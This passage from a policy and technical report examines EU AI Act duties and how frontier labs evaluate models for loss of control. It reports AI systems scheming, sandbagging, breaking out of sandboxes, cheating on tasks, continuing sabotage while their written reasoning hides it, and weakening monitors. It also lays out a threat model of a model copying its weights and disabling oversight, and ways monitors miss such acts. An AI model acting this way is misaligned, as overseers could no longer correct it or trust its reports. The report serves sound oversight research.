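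A company may search for risks to fundamental rights, conclude that none is systemic and stop there. But for loss of control, it must write scenarios, run evaluations and set risk tiers for every new model, unless it can rely on an earlier assessment that is still appropriate.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) calls the omission a significant gap. Hacker and colleagues argue that large-scale discrimination and systematically producing false information could threaten society as seriously as the specified risks. Companies can still identify such harms through the five broad types, but Hacker and colleagues doubt that this indirect route will ensure that providers or the AI Office consider them.

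The best defence of the shorter list comes from the word "specific" in the Act's definition. Hacker and colleagues consider three readings:

- A category of risk must exist only in the most advanced models. This would exclude even cyber-attacks, because older models can assist with those too.
- The level of risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models.
- The risk only has to come from something the most advanced models can do, such as writing text, even if older models can do it too.

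They would prefer a more open definition, but conclude that the second reading fits the Act best. The experts who led the drafting also called the link to frontier capabilities the core of the definition. Loss of control passes this test fairly easily, because a more capable model is likely to be better at evading its supervisors. Discrimination may fail it, because a hiring tool built on an old model could reject women just as often as one built on the newest model. The harm would then not count as systemic, however many women it affected.

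A practical argument also supports the shorter list. Whether a benefits agent treats claimants unfairly depends on the agency's rules, files and staff, which the agency can see and the laboratory usually cannot, so an FRIA is better suited to finding that kind of harm.

But this division works badly when the same harm is spread across many offices. Suppose 200 agencies use agents built on one model, and the model often misreads medical letters written in a minority language. Each agency might see two or three late payments and treat them as ordinary mistakes. The laboratory could find the pattern by testing the model on such letters, but the Code does not list discrimination as a risk that laboratories must always assess, and the agencies' FRIA duties do not start until December 2027. The Code's shorter list is a defensible interpretation of the Act, but it leaves a gap in protection.

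False ticks, where the model marks skipped work as done, fall on the other side of this division. The laboratory would study them as deception, a possible cause of loss of control. It would measure how often and how skilfully the model conceals skipped work, but might never ask which claimants go without money as a result.

### What the AI Office can demand

Since August 2026, the Commission alone has been able to enforce these duties, through the AI Office.

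| Article | Power | Possible use against hidden behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and other information needed to check compliance | Ask for all 1,000 test runs instead of five samples |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, with access through an online interface or other means, including source code | Run new tests that the laboratory did not design |
| 93 | Request safeguards, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | Stop sales until the laboratory fixes the problem |
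| 101 | Impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Penalise a company that gives misleading answers or refuses access |

A laboratory with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The powers have conditions. For example, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance only if the information it has obtained is insufficient, although it can also evaluate one to investigate systemic risks. National authorities can ask the Commission to use these powers, so an authority that traced the false ticks to the laboratory's model could ask it to act on the laboratory, rather than dealing only with the software company.

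The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers took effect, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for 100 staff in the AI safety unit. A small team can read reports and question weak arguments, but it would struggle to repeat every leading company's major evaluations.

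The AI Office also depends heavily on others to alert it. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, European Parliament member Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. 高 also reports that the Commission has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers to report suspected violations. This channel could help reveal concealed behaviour, since an engineer may see a troubling test result that never reaches the Model Report.

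### The four questions for a model

The scope of these duties suits loss of control much better than the scope of the high-risk rules does. The duties would cover the laboratory's model whether a customer used it for benefits claims, private coding work or something the laboratory had not foreseen. A less capable model that deceived its users would fall outside them unless the Commission designated it. The Code calls for companies to manage risk throughout development, but the Act exempts research before release, so it is uncertain how much of this the AI Office can enforce.

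The Code is far stronger on elicitation than Article 27 or Article 9, since it directs companies to look for deception and to allow for models that behave differently when tested. Detection still depends on the quality of the tests, and a laboratory that checked only for escape attempts might overlook a model's false reports in routine office work.

The laboratory has the best access because it can examine the model's internal activations, vary its safeguards and repeat a test thousands of times. Outside evaluators should receive similar access where their tests need it, and the AI Office can demand access itself. The software company and the benefits agency still have limited access, even though they are the ones who could connect a laboratory result with a claimant's late payment.

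At a minimum, the Code requires the full assessment before a model goes on the market. Lighter tests must start earlier, at points the company chooses, such as a stage of training or when more staff first get access. The company must judge the risks acceptable before using the model internally, but it could base that decision on the lighter tests alone. A model could therefore spend weeks writing code inside the company before an outside evaluator saw it or the AI Office received a report on it.

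## Dangerous-capability evaluations

A laboratory can run dangerous-capability evaluations on a new model before giving it access to the company's code. These evaluations test whether the model could cause loss of control if it tried, while alignment tests examine whether it would try.

Google DeepMind researchers published tests of self-proliferation in 2024 and of stealth in 2025, and the UK AI Security Institute published tests of self-replication in 2025. Both groups concluded that the models of the time posed no serious threat in these areas. Those results are now mainly of historical interest because current models can do far more.

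### One evaluation from start to finish

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) begins with a threat model, an account of how an AI model could foreseeably cause severe harm. Google then identifies the smallest set of abilities the model would need to cause that harm, and calls this a Critical Capability Level.

Suppose the laboratory behind the benefits agent follows the same method for a new model. Its engineers will use the model to write code and will give it access to the laboratory's training computers. In the laboratory's threat model, the AI copies its own weights to an outside server and alters the monitoring software so that nobody notices.

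| Ability | Why the model would need it | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Long autonomous work | The escape takes many steps, with nobody to help | Finish a software project that takes a person several days |
| Situational awareness | It has to work out where it is running and who is watching | Find out which logs record its actions |
| Stealth | It has to act without raising an alarm | Do a hidden side task while another model monitors it |
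| Sabotage skill | It has to weaken the monitoring while appearing to do its job | Add a fault to the monitoring code that a reviewer misses |
| Automated AI research | It could improve itself after the escape | Make the training of a small model more efficient |

METR, a California nonprofit that tests frontier models, has run an experiment like the stealth test. METR's *February 2026 progress report* describes an agent that works on a software task while also pursuing a different one, as a second model monitors its actions and flags anything suspicious. Detection depended on how capable the agent was relative to the monitor.

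The laboratory writes 40 tasks of this kind. The model succeeds at a task only if it completes both the ordinary job and the side task without triggering an alert.

The testers then elicit the capability, using a version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests and giving it good tools and plenty of computing time. They must also decide how many attempts to allow. A model that succeeds on 10 percent of attempts has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The single-attempt rate may be more realistic for stealth, because a real failure could alert the staff and end the attempt. The model may be able to keep trying at other tasks, such as finding a weakness in software.

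The model succeeds on 6 of the 40 tasks, or 15 percent. The laboratory has set an alert threshold of 25 percent, well below the level at which it thinks the model could evade the laboratory's monitoring. Google uses similar alert thresholds to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

The raw score is below the alert threshold, but with only 40 tasks, the upper 95 percent confidence limit is about 27 percent, which is above it. A laboratory that allows for this uncertainty would treat the alert as triggered, while one that compares only the raw score with the threshold would continue.

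If a Google model triggers an alert, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and plan a response, which usually involves more safeguards. They bring in outside experts as needed. If Google judges that the model is still far from the critical level and that the risks remain acceptable, it can change the alert threshold instead. This is reasonable when the original threshold was too cautious, but it also lets a company change the threshold after seeing the model's results.

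### How long a model can work alone

METR measures how well models complete long tasks autonomously. It estimates how long a skilled person needs for each task, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to their success rates. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length, measured in the time a skilled person needs, at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time.

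For example, suppose a model's success rate follows this formula, where t is the number of hours a person would need:

- success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + t/12)

The model has a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours, an 80 percent horizon of 3 hours, and a 99 percent horizon of only about 7 minutes. The short 99 percent horizon helps explain why METR doesn't publish a 99 percent figure. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring it accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

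Long tasks are expensive to make, so few exist. METR's January 2026 update increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours, longer than the shortest tasks in that group.

A few months later, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed two of three AI research tasks that would each take an expert more than 40 hours. Some commentators concluded that its 50 percent horizon was probably above 40 hours. That may be right, but three tasks are weak evidence, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 9 to 99 percent.

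### Safe because it is too weak

Google considers a model an acceptable risk if it reaches none of the company's capability levels, "because it should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to severe harm. This is often called the inability argument. It assumes that every serious path to harm requires certain abilities, and that the model lacks at least one of them for each path. If both hold, the model is safe whatever its aims.

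Showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability is a strong safety argument while it remains true, because nobody has a reliable way to establish a model's aims. If a laboratory can show that a weak model could not copy its own weights, it does not have to show that the model would not try to.

The argument stops holding as models improve, and it can also fail for an existing model if a customer gives that model better tools. Google has a separate, lower level for stealth and situational awareness, which a model reaches when Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" without further safeguards. After that, Google carries out periodic risk assessments that can also consider the model's alignment and the defences around it.

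Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines three arguments: its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, serious hidden misalignment is unlikely, and safeguards would probably prevent much of the possible harm. The first limitation it lists is that the models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes.

Three METR staff, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on alignment training or safeguards. If they are right, much of this reassurance might not apply to a more capable model.

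Faster progress also makes each result outdated sooner. Suppose models normally take six months to advance from the laboratory's alert threshold to the critical level, and the laboratory retests every five months. If progress doubles in speed, they take only three months, so a model could pass the critical level before the next test. Google says it may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds in this situation.

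### Where the companies draw the line

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all tie safeguards to capability thresholds, but they differ in what they measure and when the safeguards must be in place. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains the policy's threshold for automated research. The OpenAI rows come from the company's *Preparedness Framework*.

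| Company | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Google | AI use has made AI progress substantially faster than it was historically | A safety case before external or high-risk internal deployment, and stronger security |
| Google | A model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | The same, with a higher recommended level of security |
| Anthropic | A model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI helps to double the pace of progress | Plans for recording critical development work, systematic alignment assessments and reports with outside review |
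| OpenAI | High capability in a risk category | Sufficient safeguards before deployment |
| OpenAI | Critical capability in a risk category | Sufficient safeguards during development as well |

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google doesn't require its deployment safeguards for "further development", whereas OpenAI requires safeguards for models at its Critical level even if it doesn't plan to release them. OpenAI's rule is better suited to loss of control, because a model could sabotage research or steal its own weights during development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also has risk tiers specifically for loss of control.

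It can be hard to tell when a model has crossed one of these thresholds. After OpenAI's models broke into another company in July 2026, experts disagreed about whether the models had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. One told Fortune (2026) that reaching it might require a more severe kind of vulnerability, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network thought that if the break-in did not meet the threshold, OpenAI needed to explain much better how the threshold worked.

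OpenAI concluded that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in a model more recent than GPT-5.6 Sol. Being unable to rule out a dangerous capability is a sensible standard for adding safeguards under uncertainty. If a company had to prove that a model was dangerous first, weak tests would make safeguards less likely.

### Measuring the speed of research

Automated AI research could lead to loss of control if AI starts changing its successors faster than people can check the changes. Anthropic's threshold is therefore based on both the company's overall rate of progress and what a single model can do.

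To meet the threshold, the company must observe or expect a year of progress that equals two years at the earlier rate. According to Zinner, a substantial part of the increase must also plausibly come from AI rather than from more staff or computing power, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had concluded that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the filing concerns the company's direction rather than a single model.

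METR published its own study five days before the filing. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal benchmark scores, computing use and staffing, and held about 15 interviews. They mainly used AECI, Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimates.

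| Method | Pace since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other companies' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. But most of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how far the speed-up extends to less well-defined work.

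METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The earlier scores of Anthropic's models may have been too low, which would exaggerate their later improvement, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Only the first explanation would weaken the finding.

A modest change in overall progress may require a much larger change in how research gets done, as Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Model capabilities depend on training compute and on better algorithms. If only the algorithms improve faster, they must improve about two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes research labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and that computing power stays fixed, progress on algorithms grows with the square root of labour, so doubling overall progress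 takes four to nine times as much labour.

Cotra raises this to roughly ten times because new ideas become harder to find. Anthropic staff informally reported a figure of about twelve, although people are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their own work. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study, and she thinks Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

If she is even roughly right, each researcher now has far more work to supervise. The filing warns that Anthropic "may lose visibility across certain processes", which could make them hard for people to understand and control. That would be passive loss of control inside an AI company.

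### When a low score is misleading

Testers may fail to bring out what a model can do. For example, a laboratory might spend two weeks on a test, and a customer might then spend six months building better software around the same model. Google responds by testing with strong tools and extra computing power, and by setting its alert thresholds conservatively. For AI research, it also uses evidence of how much its models have sped up its own work. It reasons that this evidence shows fairly well what the models can contribute, because no outside group is likely to put much more effort into AI research than Google does.

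Tests also stop being useful once models solve nearly all the tasks. *wunan's Shortform* discusses an Anthropic system card reporting that all the company's AI research evaluations were close to this point. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Evaluators can write longer tasks, but a task that takes a person several weeks is expensive to build and check.

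Evaluations can also overstate a model's capabilities. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic checks. Code can pass every automatic test and still be too poorly written for anyone to use. A high score may therefore exaggerate a model's value to a research team, though messy code might be good enough for a model that only has to copy some files.

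Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is a deeper problem because it undermines the inability argument, which is meant to hold whatever the model's aims. If a model can choose to fail, a low score proves inability only when the model was trying, so testers need to know something about its aims. In the stealth test, a model that could complete 16 of the 40 tasks could deliberately fail ten of them, score 15 percent, and stay below the alert threshold.

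To detect deliberate underperformance, evaluators can train the model on correct solutions and see whether its score jumps, or compare its results with those of earlier models. They can also compare its test scores with its everyday work, since a model that completes difficult projects for customers but fails easier ones in an evaluation would look suspicious. This last comparison works well for programming but less well for stealth, because honest customers don't ask a model to hide things from them.

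OpenAI had Apollo Research check GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, according to *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*. Anthropic argues in its August report that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from "diffuse sandbagging", at least for the kinds of misalignment it considers most plausible. Neither approach can prove that a model did its best, but sandbagging is hard because the model has to recognise the test, guess which results matter and fail consistently without leaving signs in its reasoning.

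### Companies that grade themselves

The company that develops a model usually chooses the tasks, sets the threshold and decides whether the model has crossed it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises Google's rules for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders oversees the framework and recommends safeguards.

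Outside testers cover some risks better than others. For GPT-5.5, the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and the company Irregular all tested cyber capabilities. Nobody outside OpenAI evaluated the model for AI self-improvement, even though a mistake there could most directly affect the company's control over later models.

METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows why outside checks matter. Anthropic had argued, based partly on a staff survey, that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR found the survey's sample too small and its answer options too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own evaluations, but considered the report's evidence inadequate.

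The August report raised a subtler problem. Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but said the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

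The uncertainties are too large to tell from an estimate of 1.97 whether the true value is above or below 2. The public statement was technically defensible, but a reader would have taken it to mean that the threshold was further away.

Anthropic's chief executive supports giving embedded outside evaluators "employee-like access" and says the company has begun working with them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he also proposes legal requirements for testing and auditing. METR's November study is an example of what such access can achieve. METR took no payment for the study apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

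Anthropic could decide what the public saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could say that evidence had been redacted and share its main conclusions. This is much better than a company's unsupported word, but other researchers cannot check how METR reached its conclusions.

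### The benefits office is missing from the test

Evaluators deliberately test a model's capabilities without considering where customers will use it. This helps them find general dangers, but a model's stealth score also depends on who monitors it. A model that fails to deceive a capable laboratory monitor that reads every action could still easily deceive a case officer at the benefits agency, who sees only six ticks and a summary.

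The tests also do not measure who would be harmed. For example, the 40 stealth tasks would not show that people with long medical files are more likely to wait months for their money.

The results also do not lead to a remedy for anyone. If Google finds that a model has reached a critical level and poses a serious unmitigated risk to public safety, it aims to inform the appropriate authorities. It may then restrict the model or add safeguards. These steps do not help a claimant whose claim was wrongly delayed to reopen it, find out what happened or complain.

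### What the four questions reveal

The scope of dangerous-capability evaluations suits loss-of-control risks because they can cover a model before it has an intended purpose and can account for internal use. But companies decide much of that scope themselves. Anthropic (2026) describes its policy as voluntary. Google requires its full capability assessment only before a new frontier model's first external deployment, although it also conducts assessments at other stages.

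Dangerous-capability evaluations elicit dangerous behaviour much more effectively than an FRIA or an ordinary conformity assessment, because testers push the model towards it. A high score is good evidence that the model has the capability, but a low score is weaker evidence that it doesn't, and becomes weaker still as models get better at recognising tests.

The laboratory again has the best access. Outside evaluators get only what it grants them, which can range from a single report to eleven weeks of access to internal data.

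Laboratories can run these tests during training, early enough to keep a model away from sensitive systems. Measurements of research speed come later, because benchmark scores rise only after the work has been done. Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that it has previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it had occurred.

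## Tests for deception, sabotage and resistance to oversight

A model that could easily hide a side task from a monitor may never do so. To find out what it would do, alignment testers put it in staged situations where it could misbehave, have other models audit it, read its written reasoning, inspect its internal activations and review records of real use.

Apollo Research published the best-known early tests in December 2024. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-Context Scheming*, Meinke, Schoen and colleagues gave six models a goal and let them find information that conflicted with it, such as a plan to replace the model. Five of the six schemed in at least one kind of scenario. After OpenAI's o1 model acted covertly, it kept up the deception in more than 85 percent of its answers to follow-up questions. The study was good evidence that models could scheme, but many of its scenarios strongly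 urged the model to pursue its goal, so it was a poor guide to how often models would scheme in ordinary work.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo trained two models to reason about written rules against covert action before they acted (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*). The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini. But the trained models also wrote more often that they might be in a test, which made it harder to know how much of the improvement was real.

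### A staged chance to deceive

Suppose the laboratory behind the benefits agent wants to know whether its new model falsely reports finished work. Testers build a simulated benefits office in which some medical files are too long to read within the hourly target. They don't tell the model to skip anything, and a separate log records every file it opens.

A false tick alone is not enough for a positive result, because the model may have made a mistake. The testers therefore run four versions of the task, 200 times each, and get these invented results:

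| Version of the task | Runs with a false tick |
|---|---|
| Short attachments, tight target | 1 |
| Long attachments, no target | 3 |
| Long attachments, tight target | 24 |
| Long attachments, tight target, and a note that an auditor will check the file | 2 |

The first three rows suggest that time pressure causes the false ticks. The last row suggests that the model skips checks when it expects nobody to notice, and that kind of strategic behavior distinguishes deception from error. But the note might simply have made the model more careful, so the testers would want to read the transcripts before calling this deception.

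Anthropic ran a staged test of this kind on Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. It placed the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent of scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The figure was 3.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39 percent for Claude Mythos 5.

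The drop from 39 percent is large, but the difference between 3.1 and 3.3 percent means very little, because reliably detecting a gap that small would take roughly 120,000 independent scenarios per model. A model can step outside a sandbox without hiding it, so a positive result here is evidence of overstepping limits and only sometimes of scheming.

Outside testers can compare models from several companies on the same tasks. In early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes 25 scenarios that measure how often AI agents cheat.

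| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 percent |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 percent |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 percent |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9 percent |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 percent |

Two Google models have average cheating rates of 8 and 63 percent, so a company's name is a poor guide to how its models behave. The averages also don't show how cheating is spread across scenarios, which a customer would need to know. A model would score 4 percent if it always cheated in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others, or if it cheated 4 percent of the time in all of them. The first kind of model would be safe for most customers but useless for one whose work resembles that scenario, while the second would be a small risk to everybody.

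The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has also tested for sabotage of safety research using "continuation" cases, in which the model takes over a task where sabotage has already begun and testers see whether it carries on. Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7 percent of cases and other models in 0 to 4 percent, according to Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research*. In most of the Mythos Preview cases, the written reasoning did not match the output. This makes the cases more worrying than the rate alone would be, because a supervisor who trusted the reasoning would have misunderstood what the model was doing.

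The continuation rate does not measure how often a model would start sabotaging research by itself. A model may also notice that it did not write the earlier part of the record and become suspicious. The Institute's testers measured this ability, which they call prefill awareness.

Staged tests can produce false alarms and can also miss real misconduct. If the instructions are vague, a model may reasonably interpret them as permission to use a file, and the testers will count the misunderstanding as misconduct. The testers will find nothing if the scenario lacks the conditions that would lead the model to misbehave in real work.

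### Audits by other models

Automated audits can cover more scenarios than people could write and read themselves. One AI model plays the user and invents the situation, the model under test responds, and a third model scores the transcript for behaviour such as lying or resisting correction. Anthropic's open-source tool Petri runs audits of this kind. A transcript counts as a positive if it scores above a set level and, preferably, a person confirms it.

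*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the tests in the system card for Mythos 5.2. These cover impossible tasks, attempts to protect the model's goals from retraining, self-serving bias, and publishing harmful content to public software registries. Impossible tasks are the closest to the benefits case, because a model that cannot do the work must either admit this or pretend otherwise.

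The judge's mistakes matter most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a laboratory audits 2,000 conversations and the model deceives the user in ten. The judge catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. It then flags about 49 conversations, of which about 40 contain no deception, so someone has to read all 49 before the laboratory can report a rate.

An auditor model can also miss the relevant situation, producing thousands of conversations about blackmail and self-preservation without including one about a benefits office with long attachments. If the auditor, the judge and the tested model come from the same company, they may miss the same problems. Machine-written conversations may also have a recognisable style that helps the tested model detect the test.

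### Reading the written reasoning

Most frontier models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor, usually another model, can check these steps for warning signs. The clearest is a stated intention to conceal something, such as "the officer won't open this file, so I'll mark it as done". Another is a mismatch between the reasoning and the final answer.

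Reading a model's written reasoning can catch a plan before the model carries it out, and can help to tell deception from error. But this only works if the model needs to write its reasoning down and does so candidly. The Institute's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported in December that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the Institute had expected.

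The Institute used mathematics problems to measure how much models can work out without writing any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student competitor about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). Models tested earlier could only solve problems that would take about six minutes. A model that can do this much without writing its reasoning down could also plan a simple deception that way. Skipping a medical check takes hardly any planning, so even an older model acting as the benefits agent might leave no trace of it in its written reasoning.

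The testers also asked models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models were better at this than earlier ones, though they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The test measured whether models can censor their reasoning when told to, so it doesn't show how often they do so unprompted.

Developers have seen similar changes. Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors, and OpenAI reported a marked decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they learned they were being monitored. Some evidence is reassuring. When OpenAI's agents tried to alter their own activity records and weaken the monitoring of internal work, they said so openly in their reasoning, and METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered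 with its reasoning.

Training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable. If a company rewards reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning without changing what it does. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, highlights Anthropic's disclosure that it had exposed written reasoning to this kind of grading pressure. Without that disclosure, outsiders could not know how much to trust a chain of thought that shows no sign of a problem.

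If models' reasoning becomes uninformative, monitors will have to rely on actions. The Institute tested this by telling models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor read only their actions. A version of Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards refused in 64 percent of runs. When it did try to escape from the weakest sandbox, it got out without triggering an alert in 45 percent of attempts. Earlier models did so in less than 15 percent, and a newer model codenamed DERWENT, whose developer the Institute has not named, did so in 32 percent.

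This does not conflict with Anthropic's 3.1 percent, which is how often the model overstepped without being told to. The Institute told the model to escape and measured whether the monitor noticed. If the model refused as often in the weakest sandbox as in the others, it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs there. The monitor still caught almost every escape that needed the most complex actions.

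UK AISI concludes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. It considers monitoring still useful where the behaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. The benefits agency could make the behaviour in its own case hard to hide by keeping an independent record of opened files.

### Inspecting the model's internals

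Testers who have the model's weights can look at its activations while it works. The simplest tool is a probe. To build one, they collect activations from many examples in which the model is honest and many in which it deceives. They then find a set of weights that separates the two groups:

- score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Each a is one activation, each w is the weight the probe gives it, and b is a constant. A score above a threshold counts as a positive. The testers set this threshold on examples they did not use to build the probe, because otherwise the probe would look more accurate than it is.

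A probe does not depend on what the model writes, so it is an attractive backup as the model's written reasoning becomes less informative. But if all the deceptive examples it is trained on come from staged scenarios, the probe may learn to recognise a dramatic story instead of deception, and miss something as mundane as a falsely ticked box. A low score also can't prove that the model is honest, since the model may represent deception in a way the probe has not learned.

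Anthropic uses a more elaborate procedure in its audits. An AI investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states examines each transcript, and an AI judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readouts connect a state, such as an intention to mislead, with something the model did. This is a stricter test than finding the state alone, but it depends on the judgement of two more models, which can give a convincing but wrong explanation of the activations.

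In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts for the Institute in May 2026 and examined five sources of evidence for overseers, including behaviour, written reasoning and internal activations. They concluded that the foundations of present oversight are likely to erode unless developers intervene, and they recommend investing in newer techniques as fallbacks. That is sensible, but some changes could weaken several methods at once, so a laboratory should not count five methods as five independent chances to catch the same deception.

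### Reviewing records of real use

Laboratories also search the records of models doing real work. A monitor flags suspicious behaviour, a second stage removes false alarms, and people read the remaining cases. A case counts as positive if a reviewer confirms that the model did something unauthorised or gave a false account of its actions.

According to ai.rud.is (2026), a monitor that reads both prompts and responses covers roughly half of the text that Anthropic's internal agents process. A second stage of monitoring passes about 50 agent sessions a week to researchers for manual review. If the first monitor flagged nine in ten of the covert acts it read, it would still miss about 55 percent of all covert acts, because half of the text never reaches it. Anthropic acknowledges gaps in coverage and other weaknesses but details them only in its unredacted risk report. In early 2026, a METR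 employee spent three weeks looking for further weaknesses and found several, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows that the incidents a company finds depend on which transcripts it searches. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. In August, while gathering material for METR, staff noticed that the search had left out some transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, and they found a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This review found nothing else as serious.

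The result of this huge search is decent evidence that Anthropic did not overlook another break-in of the same kind, but it doesn't tell us about false reports inside a closed system. An agent doesn't need the internet to tick a box without opening a file, so the first scan would have discarded its transcript. Many of the transcripts also came from tests and training rather than customers' work.

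### When a model suspects a test

The Institute tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, and in 96 percent of runs the model considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation. In another of the Institute's tests, Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. If models behave better when they suspect a test, they may behave worse in everyday work than their test results suggest.

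Suppose a model acts as if it is being tested in a share s of runs, and misbehaves at rate a in those runs and at rate u in the rest. The testers will observe:

- observed rate = s × a + (1 − s) × u

If a model recognizes 96 percent of its tests as tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves half the time when it takes a setting for real, testers would see it misbehave in only 2 percent of tests. They would report that the model is fairly well behaved.

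A completely clean result is also weaker evidence if the model suspected a test. If none of 500 runs shows misconduct, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the misconduct rate is about 0.6 percent. If the model suspected a test in 480 of those runs, only the other 20 show how it behaves when it does not suspect one, and the limit rises to about 14 percent.

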